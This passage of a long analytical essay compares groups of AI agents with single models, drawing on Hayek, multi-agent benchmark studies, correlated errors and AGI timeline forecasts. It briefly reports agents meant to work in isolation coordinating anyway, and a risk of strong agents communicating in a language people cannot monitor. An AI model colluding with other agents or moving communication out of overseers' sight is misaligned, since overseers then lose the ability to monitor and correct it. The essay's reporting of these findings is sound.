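Thinking faster also doesn't make everything else faster. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times as fast, with access to computers but no way to do new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of 50. A standard formula from computing shows what that implies. If a share w of the work can't be hurried and the rest runs s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

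1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If s is 1,000, a fiftyfold gain means that w is about 1.9 per cent, so unavoidable waiting of about 2 per cent is enough to lose 95 per cent of the possible gain. If w were 10 per cent, the job would go only about ten times as fast. Fifty is Yudkowsky's guess, not a measurement, and such estimates vary so much because the gain depends heavily on w. A group faces the same limit on any single experiment, but it can run many at once if it has enough hands and equipment.

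#### Hayek's point about local knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek raised a deeper difficulty in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argued against central planning of the economy. He pointed out that nobody ever has all the facts a planner would need to calculate the best use of resources. The facts are scattered among people who know the "particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper who has learned which cargo vessels are about to sail half empty.

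Markets use this knowledge without collecting it. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it even if they don't know about the mine. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes a price as a usable summary of vast amounts of detail. A price also loses detail. The price of petrol, for example, may leave out the damage from carbon emissions unless a government adds a tax.

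This shows the weak step in the argument about the hundred engineers, which assumed that everything relevant was inside the machine. A mind in one building can think a million times as fast as the shipper and still not know which vessels are half empty.

More sensors could give a machine some of the knowledge now spread among many people, and a machine with access to every shipping record might outdo a human shipper. In the 1960s the economist Oskar Lange replied to Hayek by suggesting that a computer could now solve the planners' equations almost at once. But the computer would still need the right numbers, and some are hard to obtain. A baker may know by touch when dough is ready and be unable to explain how. A buyer has a reason to understate what he would pay, and often reveals it only when the alternative is to go without. Other facts don't exist until somebody opens a shop and sees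 whether anyone comes in.

All of this requires being in many places and having some way to get honest information from people whose interests differ, but it doesn't require separate minds as such. One machine with a million cameras and robot hands would meet the first requirement. Whether it was one mind or many would depend on how much it decided centrally.

A very fast mind with work to do in many places has a reason to become a group. A signal takes at least about 0.13 seconds to travel to the far side of the Earth and back, which would feel like 37 hours to a mind a million times as fast as a person's. Such a mind would get more done by leaving a copy of itself on the other side of the world and letting the copy make decisions there.

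Hayek's argument therefore supports a practical form of irreducibility. Groups have an advantage wherever information is local, hard to transmit or unsafe to take on trust. They have no such advantage in Go and little in pure mathematics, where a single page can state the whole problem.

### Have language models already absorbed the collective record?

A defender of measuring AI against one person could also reply that, even if civilisation holds most human knowledge, a language model has been trained on a large part of what civilisation has written. A system that looks like an individual would then already contain much of the collective's knowledge, and testing it against one person would, if anything, underrate it.

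Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues accept the premise but conclude that large models are best understood as a new cultural and social technology rather than as intelligent agents. Like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, the models let people use information that others have gathered. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. *AI as Social Technology* restates the argument and calls it a category error to treat these models as self-motivated agents in the making.

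On this account, a model holds something closer to a summary of the collective record than to the record itself. Farrell and colleagues stress that the summary leaves things out, and that models tend to be most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare or new. The record is also partial. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger say that ten languages account for about 80 per cent of online content, although people speak more than 7,000. The record also leaves out what Hayek's shipper and the baker knew but never wrote down.

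A summary of past results also differs from the activity that produced them. A scientific field has journals, but it also has people who notice that a result looks wrong, run the experiment again and argue about it. Farrell and colleagues say that cultural technologies work only because individuals can perceive a changing world, revise their ideas about it and come up with new goals. "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation," they write. This counts against the idea that reading a civilisation's records amounts to matching the civilisation. It also poses a problem for the strongest collectivists, because it makes culture depend on the abilities of individuals.

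Their view of the models has aged less well. In March 2025 they wrote that large models simply sample and generate text, have no conception of truth and falsity, and won't become agents through scaling (training on more data with more computing power). They allowed that artificial systems might one day have the human capacities in question, but thought all current systems were still very far from them. Since then GPT-6 Astra has solved nearly all the hardest FrontierMath problems, and it is hard to see what existing text a model could summarise to do that. Developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers, which rewards being right and not just sounding like the training data. The comparison with a library still works for a model's general knowledge, but poorly for its mathematics.

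James Evans co-wrote both this article and the 2026 argument about societies of AI agents. The two are less opposed than they look, because the 2025 article already suggested letting different models debate one another to draw on the variety of views in their training data. But it is hard to maintain both that models are no more agents than a card catalogue is and that billions of them will soon form institutions. The later article seems to have quietly dropped the first claim.

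The reply about absorbed culture would be much stronger if models could add to the record as well as summarise it, and there is some early evidence that they can. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) describes a population of small language models that solved mathematics problems, checked one another's solutions, stored those that passed and then trained on the store. Their scores rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points on average and came closer to those of much larger models. When Zhuang removed parts of the system one at a time, peer checking mattered most for keeping progress from slipping back. This looks like a ratchet, but a limited one, because benchmark problems have answers that somebody already knows. The models were catching up with human knowledge, not extending it.

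*GlossoGen* (2026) reports something closer to culture in the ordinary sense. Language models that had to communicate developed their own language and passed it on, and the paper concludes that current models have "the requisite ingredients for cumulative cultural evolution". Only sufficiently strong models could develop a language, but weaker ones could learn it from them. Similarly, most people who use algebra could never have invented it. This asymmetry also creates a risk that a few strong agents could corrupt the communication of a much larger and weaker population, perhaps in a language that people can't monitor. Testing a weak model on its own would miss both the language it could learn from stronger models and the harm it could pick up in the process.

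## How groups of AI systems perform compared with one

Developers now run AI agents in groups, so researchers can test claims about such groups directly. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly takes a step, such as running a search or editing a file, reads the result and chooses the next step. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that divide work, exchange messages or check one another. The agents may be copies of one model or different models.

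A group of five AI agents costs more to run than one agent. Unlike an employer, though, an AI developer can instead let a single agent think five times as long or attempt the task five times. A fair test therefore gives the single agent the same budget as the group, but many published tests don't.

### Four ways to build a group

In the simplest kind of group, the members don't communicate. A developer asks one model the same question many times, with some randomness in its answers, and takes the most common answer. This usually beats a single attempt, for the same reason that pooling human judgements works. But if the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one, extra attempts make that wrong answer more likely to be chosen. If a program can check the answers, one correct attempt is enough, even when a wrong answer is more common. A model that solves a problem on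 one attempt in five will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Another common design has an orchestrator, an agent that splits the job into parts, hands them to sub-agents and assembles the results. The sub-agents can work at the same time. Each starts with an empty context (the text a model can take in at once), so a long job doesn't have to fit into one agent's memory. The design fails when the parts depend heavily on one another, when a sub-agent lacks a fact it needs, or when the orchestrator accepts bad work. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Mert Cemri and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure from records of failed runs. It sorts them into three groups that would also be familiar in a badly run office: poor instructions or design, agents working at cross purposes, and missing or careless checking.

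In a debate, agents answer separately, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for two or three rounds. This gives them a chance to catch errors, as the groups of students did with the card puzzle. But an agent may also give up a correct answer. According to *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), an agent's accuracy falls as more peers argue against it, as those peers become more capable and as their arguments get longer, though length is not a good reason to accept an argument.

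Agents can also trade. One agent advertises a job, others offer to do it at a price, and the buyer chooses an offer. In principle, such a market can use knowledge scattered among its agents, as Hayek said human markets do. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Gagan Bansal, Wenyue Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated such a market and found that buying agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave sellers 10 to 30 times as much advantage from speed as from quality. Few experiments compare a market of agents with a single agent, and most of the evidence concerns sampling, orchestrators and debate.

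### Better organisation or just more tokens?

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, June 2025) reports that a lead agent with sub-agents outperformed a single agent by 90 per cent on the company's internal test of research tasks. But teams typically used about 15 times as many tokens (the words or parts of words that language models read and write) as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent. Providers charge by the token, so a team cost nearly four times as much as one agent. On a public web-browsing test, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the differences in performance. The article concludes that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem.

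Debate between AI agents compares less well with a single model when the single model gets more than one attempt. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single run was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average, five debating agents were right 71.5 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among the agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7 per cent of the time. The debate was 4.5 points more accurate than a single run, but it used more computation than the vote and was 3.2 points less accurate.

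Five of the nine studies compared teams of AI systems with one system given a single attempt and with one given several. Teams beat the single attempt in 123 comparisons, but they no longer won 53 of these when the one system had several attempts. Against baselines with several attempts or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and did no better in 74 per cent of comparisons. These figures don't show how often teams help in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits. Inventors' own tests may be biased in favour of teams. One method beat its inventors' baselines by 8.9 points but trailed by 2.4 in a later audit.

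There is a theoretical reason to expect such results. Let Y be the correct answer, X the material that every agent sees, and H everything the agents write to one another. If no agent has private evidence or outside help, then

I(Y; H | X) = 0

which means that, to an ideal reasoner who already has X, the conversation H gives no further information about Y. Real models are not ideal reasoners. A conversation may help them work out what the question already implies, but thinking longer or trying again may help just as much.

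Communication can help when agents have different facts. Suppose three agents each know the result of one coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Any two of them together can only guess, but all three can answer with certainty if they share their results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists two other conditions under which communication can help: an outside check, such as a program's tests, and a mix of models that make different mistakes.

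Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens. The questions required linking several facts, such as finding the birthplace of a film's director. One agent matched or beat the teams, though usually not by much. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi took 96 comparisons from this study, and teams were ahead in 32 of them and trailed by 0.7 points on average. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when a single agent makes poor use of its context, or when the team can use more computation. Researchers still have no agreed measure that separates the benefits of collaboration from those of using more resources, according to *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026).

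### Tasks that suit a team

Exam questions are a poor test of teamwork because they contain little work to divide. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, used longer tasks in which agents had to search, use software and respond to what they found. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, with the same tools and instructions. The single agent could take about as many steps in total as a whole team.

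In one kind of team, the agents never communicated, and a final step joined their results. The other kinds had an orchestrator, peer-to-peer discussion or both. The table compares the first two kinds with a single agent.

| Task | One agent's success rate | Change with an orchestrator | Change with separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1% | −11% |
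| Web research | 31.8% | 0% | −35% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50% | −70% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |

The changes are relative, so the 81 per cent gain in financial analysis means that the success rate rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. Peer-to-peer discussion did best in web research and office tasks, where it raised success by 9 and 6 per cent respectively. The average change across all tasks and team designs was −0.3 per cent, but results varied greatly between tasks.

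Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read regulatory news while others study company filings and operations. A single agent has to do these in turn and often doesn't get far into any of them. By contrast, planning in Minecraft, a building game, goes one step at a time. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe and putting the blocks in place. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The extra messages used up effort that the agents needed for planning.

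The table also helps distinguish the effects of parallel work from those of coordination. In financial analysis, agents that never exchanged a message gained about 20 percentage points over one agent, and an orchestrator added about 8 more, so most of the benefit came from working in parallel. Coordination mattered more in web research, where separate agents did much worse than one agent and adding an orchestrator only brought the team up to the single agent's level.

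Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks, because there is less to gain and coordination takes just as much effort. If so, each improvement in models should make teams less useful on the tasks people already give them, though people may then give them harder ones. The threshold has exceptions in both directions. Peer-to-peer teams did better than a single agent on office tasks, where one agent already succeeded 63 per cent of the time, and the orchestrator did badly on command-line tasks, where one agent succeeded only 34 per cent of the time.

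Some of the study's other numbers are easy to misread. Kim and colleagues say that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in failed tasks. On average, separate agents failed 63 per cent of tasks and a single agent failed 53 per cent, about 1.2 times as many. The budgets also weren't equal in every sense, since Kim and colleagues report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. For software fixing and command-line work, each model attempted only 20 tasks, so the orchestrator's 3 per cent loss in software fixing amounts to two or three more failures in 160 attempts.

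From these results, Kim and colleagues built a formula that picked the best design for 87 per cent of the cases they had held back for testing. It predicted scores much less well, explaining about 37 per cent of the variation. A simpler version based only on the model's ability and the number of tools and agents explained 36 per cent, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little.

The number of agents also matters within a single design. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built applications, and teams of around eight used the fewest tokens per agent. In larger teams, the extra coordination outweighed the savings. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book on software projects, which warned that adding people to a late project makes it later.

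### Why copies gain little from pooling

Copies of one model have learned the same things from the same data, so they tend to share misconceptions. Their answers differ only because of chance or different instructions. Telling one copy to act as a lawyer and another as an engineer changes what they emphasise, but gives neither knowledge that the other lacks.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If K agents make equally variable estimates, and any two agents' errors correlate at ρ, then their average removes as much random error as the average of

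K / (1 + (K − 1) · ρ)

independent agents. If ρ is 0.5, ten agents are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a million agents are worth two. If ρ is 0.2, no number of agents is worth more than five.

Using models from several companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reduced the correlation between errors by mixing a Llama model with a Qwen model, but voting accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

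Discussion can make shared errors worse. Suppose that in each round of a debate, a wrong agent has a chance a of becoming right, and a right agent has a chance b of becoming wrong. The group's average accuracy then moves towards

p* = a / (a + b)

wherever it starts. If a is 20 per cent and b is 10 per cent, p* is two-thirds. Agents that start at 60 per cent improve to 62 per cent after one round, while agents that start at 80 per cent fall to 76. This may be part of the reason why teams help weak agents more than strong ones. A reliable outside check changes the result, because it stops agents from replacing right answers with wrong ones. As b approaches zero, p* approaches 100 per cent.

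Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also had five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, debate 250 exam questions for three rounds. They got 56.7 per cent right. A vote among 16 separate answers got 58.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but used almost 30 per cent fewer tokens. Debate used more tokens because each copy had to reread the others' answers in every round. The debating copies also agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to 16.4 per cent of questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five answers given separately, so their agreement was not a reliable sign that they were right.

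Testing agents one at a time misses other group effects. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can amplify individual models' biases, create new ones or override the models' preferences. These effects don't grow steadily with the size of the group. Above a critical size, the group's behaviour became predictable, though not necessarily correct.

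The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats the amount of synergy in groups of identical agents as an open question. The evidence so far suggests that it depends on how the copies are used. Shared blind spots greatly reduce the value of having copies vote or criticize each other's work. They matter much less when copies divide the work, since ten copies of a competent translator can translate ten chapters at once. Copies may also coordinate more easily than different agents because they interpret instructions in the same way.

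### Hidden profiles in AI groups

Agents with different facts have more to gain from talking, but only if they mention those facts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a hidden-profile task like the one Stasser and Titus gave their students. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six others, which favoured the right one.

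One copy of an AI system with all the evidence chose the correct candidate 92.5 per cent of the time. Five copies that debated with the evidence divided among them chose correctly 18.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Every agent mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6 per cent of cases. Most agents first chose the wrong candidate, and when all four peers agreed with an agent's wrong choice, it changed its mind only 4.4 per cent of the time. When the researcher replaced the peers' messages with messages about unrelated questions, that figure rose to 63 per cent.

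Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, don't necessarily avoid this problem. A version of DeepSeek-R1 was right in all 50 cases when it had the full evidence and in none when the evidence was divided among agents. Of the text it produced, 94 per cent was thinking that the other agents never saw.

These were small models, but stronger ones have the same difficulty. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) covers 15 leading models. Groups solved about 30 per cent of the tasks when the information was divided among their members, while single agents with all of it solved about 81 per cent. A developer can often avoid the problem by giving one agent all the documents, which is seldom possible with human experts. This doesn't work when the information can't be combined because of privacy rules,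 rival owners or its volume.

Instructions may help AI agents work together. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes a guessing game in which agents received only feedback about the group's result. They complemented one another best when each had a distinct persona and was told to consider what the others might do. This resembles the link between social sensitivity and performance in human groups, though according to the paper, more work is needed to establish when AI groups develop real synergy.

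### Debates inside one model

A single agent may already have some of the benefits of a group. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Junsol Kim, Shiyang Lai and colleagues (2026) found that the reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write before they answer often reads like a conversation, with questions, objections and agreement between different perspectives. Evans and colleagues, who include two of the study's authors, attribute part of these models' advantage on hard problems to this internal debate rather than to longer thinking alone.

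Two kinds of experiment support this claim. The researchers strengthened the conversational behaviour and accuracy rose, which is better evidence than a correlation between debate and success. They also trained basic models with rewards only for correct answers, and the models began to ask more questions and change perspective more often.

A single model can propose an answer, attack it and repair it, which is much of what a good group does. This blurs the line between one mind and many if the line depends on what the reasoning looks like. But the voices in the model's reasoning draw on the same learned facts and the same text, so they can't add information that the model lacks. People's second guesses had a similar limit in Vul and Pashler's experiment.

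A single model may reason like a group, which also complicates comparisons between agents and teams. In their study of team designs, Kim and colleagues count a model that criticises its own work as one agent because all of its reasoning happens in a single loop. This rule is sensible for an experiment, but when one reasoning model beats a team, an internal discussion may be beating an external one. The internal discussion has the advantage that every voice can see everything the others have written. Counting agents is therefore a poor way to measure how much group-like reasoning an AI system contains.

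### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

General intelligence might first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which is general by itself. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this hypothesis patchwork AGI.

One proposed example is a financial report produced by four AI agents. Agent A takes the request and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, and agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends. Agent A then writes the report. None of the four could have produced it alone. With enough such agents, and a way for them to find and hire one another, the network might handle any intellectual task a person can.

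The argument for expecting this is mainly economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers build agents for particular niches. Shared protocols (standard formats for requests between programs) let agents from different companies work together. Tomašev and colleagues think that general ability could accumulate slowly as agents join, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. The timing would also depend on how easily firms can replace human work with agents. Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity, and if firms adopted agents as slowly, the network could have too few connections to be very intelligent.

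K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which companies build many systems that each perform a limited task with limited time and resources. One of those tasks is developing new services, so the collection can keep expanding until it covers everything people want done. Drexler argued that AI could therefore reach superintelligent levels, and even automate its own development, without anyone building a single agent that pursues its own goals.

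*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes adding specialists, such as an expert in customs rules, instead of retraining one giant model. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that a collection of isolated experts would count as general intelligence even without a common principle behind their abilities, because human expertise is also mostly a patchwork. This claim is about the definition of general intelligence, so it doesn't depend on anyone building such a collection.

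The best argument against the hypothesis is the recent history of AI. Since 2019, general language models have replaced specialised programs for many tasks, including translation, summarising and sorting text by sentiment. Bloomberg trained a large model on financial documents in 2023, and the general-purpose GPT-4 soon outperformed it on several financial tests. A current general model can also do the jobs of all four agents in the report's example if it has a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code, because the agents differ more in their tools than in their intelligence.

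Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialists may remain slightly cheaper even if the best models become much less expensive. That could well keep specialists in use, but it doesn't show that a network of them will become general first. Tomašev and colleagues also argued that single models had uneven abilities, partly because most had time horizons below three hours on software tasks, but leading models have since far exceeded that. If Chen and his colleagues are right that today's language models already amount to AGI, then AGI arrived in single models and the hypothesis is wrong about the order.

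According to a Russian news report, *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта*, the Google DeepMind researchers accept that there is no convincing evidence of a patchwork AGI yet, and that AGI may instead appear as one universal model. They argue for preparing now because networks of agents are becoming more complex either way. Long before a network is general, it may also be able to do things that none of its members can, and testing the members individually would not reveal those abilities.

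### AI groups outside the laboratory

In July 2026, one engineer, Jarred Sumner, used about 50 agent workflows to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. According to Genewein and colleagues, the program had 500,000 lines and the port took under two weeks. A single programmer working by hand could not have done it nearly that fast.

The Bun port shows what a group of similar agents can do when the work divides well. The existing program specified what the new one had to do, and its tests could catch many mistakes. The agents didn't need to invent a design or agree on what users wanted. The port is weaker evidence that teams beat single agents, because nobody gave one agent the same job and budget. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how the port is reported, because it sells coding agents and has owned Bun since December 2025.

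Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. Evans and colleagues call it an early glimpse of a future with billions of interacting minds. *Superminds Test* (2026) examined whether its agents were collectively intelligent and found little sign that they were. On questions they could have solved together, their joint accuracy was 0.14 per cent, about a hundredth of a single model's. The study also found that 98.4 per cent of posts received no comments.

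This is good evidence that a large number of agents doesn't become an intelligent group by itself. We can infer little from it about groups that someone has organised, since nobody had given these agents a common goal or a reason to help. People would also do badly under those conditions. But agents can coordinate even when nobody wants them to. In August 2026, METR reported that agents meant to work in isolation had acted together.

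### Mixed groups of people and AI

Most AI systems at work belong to groups that include people. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, a person working with an AI did better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Matching the best member is a demanding standard that many human groups also fail to meet.

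Combining people with AI tended to worsen performance on decisions, such as spotting fake reviews, and improve it on tasks that involved creating something. When people were better than the AI, they could usually tell when to use its advice, and the pair did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, people often overruled it when they shouldn't have. Most of these experiments used older systems that gave a single recommendation, so the average may not apply to agents that can discuss a problem and do part of the work.

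In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared AI with a human colleague by assigning 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with people who worked alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. On average, AI helped one person about as much as a colleague did, and a colleague added almost nothing once the person had AI. But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce ideas that ranked in the top tenth. The experiment lasted a day and used teams of two, so it doesn't show whether AI could replace a department whose members have worked together for years.

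People who lead human teams well also seem to lead AI agents well. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) reports an experiment in which leaders solved problems with groups of agents and with several randomly assigned groups of people. Their results with agents correlated strongly with how much they improved the human groups. The best leaders in both settings asked more questions and shared the conversation more evenly, which helps bring out facts that only one member knows.

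*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 240 tasks covering eight dimensions of teamwork. Unlike tests in which a model works alone, the benchmark rates one agent as a teammate, but it doesn't measure what a whole team can do.

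## How forecasts move from one human-level system to many

Knowing when the first human-level AI will arrive isn't enough to predict how much work AI will be doing a year later. Developers can copy the system, and some groups of copies achieve far more than one copy while others achieve less. A complete forecast therefore has four parts: a date for a system that matches a person, an estimate of how many copies people will run and how fast, a rule for how much the copies achieve together, and an allowance for things that more thinking can't speed up, such as experiments, chip supplies and institutions. Most public arguments about timelines concern only the date.

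### When one system matches a person

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI in April and May 2026. To qualify, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a system must beat an imaginary professional on at least 90 per cent of useful tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. After including the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't happen this century, an expert with these forecasts would give even odds by around 2057.

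The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects its main milestone, the "Automated Coder", much sooner. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland both moved their dates later during 2025, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*. In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer*. The project then shortened its timelines slightly in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

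The table puts these dates beside those from Metaculus's question list of July 2026 and from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers.

| Milestone | Forecasters | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2028 |
| The same | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2030 |
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | mid-2028 |
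| Automated Coder | Lifland | mid-2030 |
| "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus | August 2028 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus | October 2032 |
| AI beats good professionals in every non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047 |
| The same | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply | AI Impacts | 2047 |
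| Machines could fully automate every occupation | AI Impacts | 2116 |

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from differences between the milestones. On the institute's panel, experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) differ by two or three years on the same milestone, while the dates for eight-hour software tasks and AGI are about twenty years apart. Wording matters too, because the researchers' answers for AI Impacts' last two milestones are 69 years apart even though the two mean almost the same thing. A machine that can do every task could presumably do every occupation.

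The forecasters also disagree about the pace of progress. The institute's panel expected the best AI to complete tasks of three to four hours 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This suggests that the panel was too cautious about the nearest milestone, though one early result doesn't show that 2050 is too late for AGI.

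The Automated Coder is defined by whether a company would give up its whole engineering staff before giving up its AI, which isn't really a comparison with one person. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore have to consider how many copies the company runs and how well they work together. Their dates already include part of the later steps, while the institute's AGI could arrive when the world can run only a few copies.

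### Musk's two dates

Elon Musk often gives one date for AI that is smarter than any one human and another for AI that is smarter than all humans together. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, reported his guess that AI would pass any single human around the end of 2025. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, quotes him as adding in the same interview that the "total amount of sort of sentient compute" of AI would probably exceed all humans in five years. Musk has since repeated both predictions in several forms.

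| When Musk spoke | Smarter than any one human | Smarter than all humans together |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | end of 2025 | 2029 |
| 2025 | 2026 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 |
| Summer 2026 | end of 2027, for anything digital | about 2031 |

The 2025 version comes from TelecomLive's *Elon Musk predicts big on AI*, and the January one from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026*. The newest pair comes from two separate statements. Infobae's *Elon Musk advierte sobre el avance de la IA* (2026) covers an interview in which Musk again predicted that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's Bold Timeline* reports his 31 August post that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

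Marcus judges that the single-human forecast of 2024 didn't come true, and he is right on any ordinary reading. GPT-5, released in August 2025, fell well short of the educated adult in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. In April 2026, the best model on METR's list still reached 80 per cent success only on software tasks of up to about an hour and a half. Musk could reply that GPT-5 knew more facts than any human alive and that "smarter" has no agreed test, a point researchers made at the time in Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick*. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording proposed that an AI smarter than an individual would have to handle completely new problems better than people do, without data from humans solving similar ones.

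Musk's forecast for all humans together isn't due until 2029, but over 28 months he postponed it by about 27 months and his forecast for one human by 24. The date for all humans is therefore still roughly five years away. Marcus describes the August post as the old prediction with a later date. The new prediction is also harder to fulfill, because "anything digital" describes the combined abilities of many specialists.

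A count of computing power connects Musk's two dates. He said in 2024 that AI hardware was growing at least tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow about 2,000 times in the little over three years between his dates. If the first AI to match a person already ran as four million copies, there would be eight billion copies by the second date, one for each human being. But to match humanity, the copies would also have to divide their work, share what they learn and correct one another as well as humanity does, which a count of computing power does not measure.

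### From one copy to millions

Raising and educating a person takes about two decades, but a developer can copy a trained model, along with anything it has stored since training, as soon as suitable chips are available. The number of copies therefore depends mostly on the supply and price of computing power.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that supply from three yearly trends. Computing per dollar grows about 1.5 times, investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these raise "effective compute" by 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 times a year, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, so each AI copy running today could be replaced by ten billion copies, more than the number of people alive.

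Investment can't keep growing 2.5 times a year for ten years, because that would multiply spending by about 9,500. If the world now spent only $100 billion a year on AI hardware, it would be spending $950 trillion a year by the end, several times the output of the world economy. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this doubt and also give a figure that assumes no growth in investment. Better hardware and algorithms alone would cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year, or about a million times in ten years. Work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. Prices charged to customers have fallen even faster since 2023, partly because of competition.

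These figures apply to work that today's AI can already do. A more capable model may need much more computing per copy, and its owners may prefer to spend their chips on training the next model. The first human-level system could even cost more than a human worker, and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows it to cost up to five times as much. At that limit, a company with a fixed payroll could afford only a fifth as many copies as people. If the cost then fell fourfold a year, copies would cost the same as people after about 14 months and a thousandth as much after about six years. A million cheap AI workers could therefore easily arrive several years after the first AGI.

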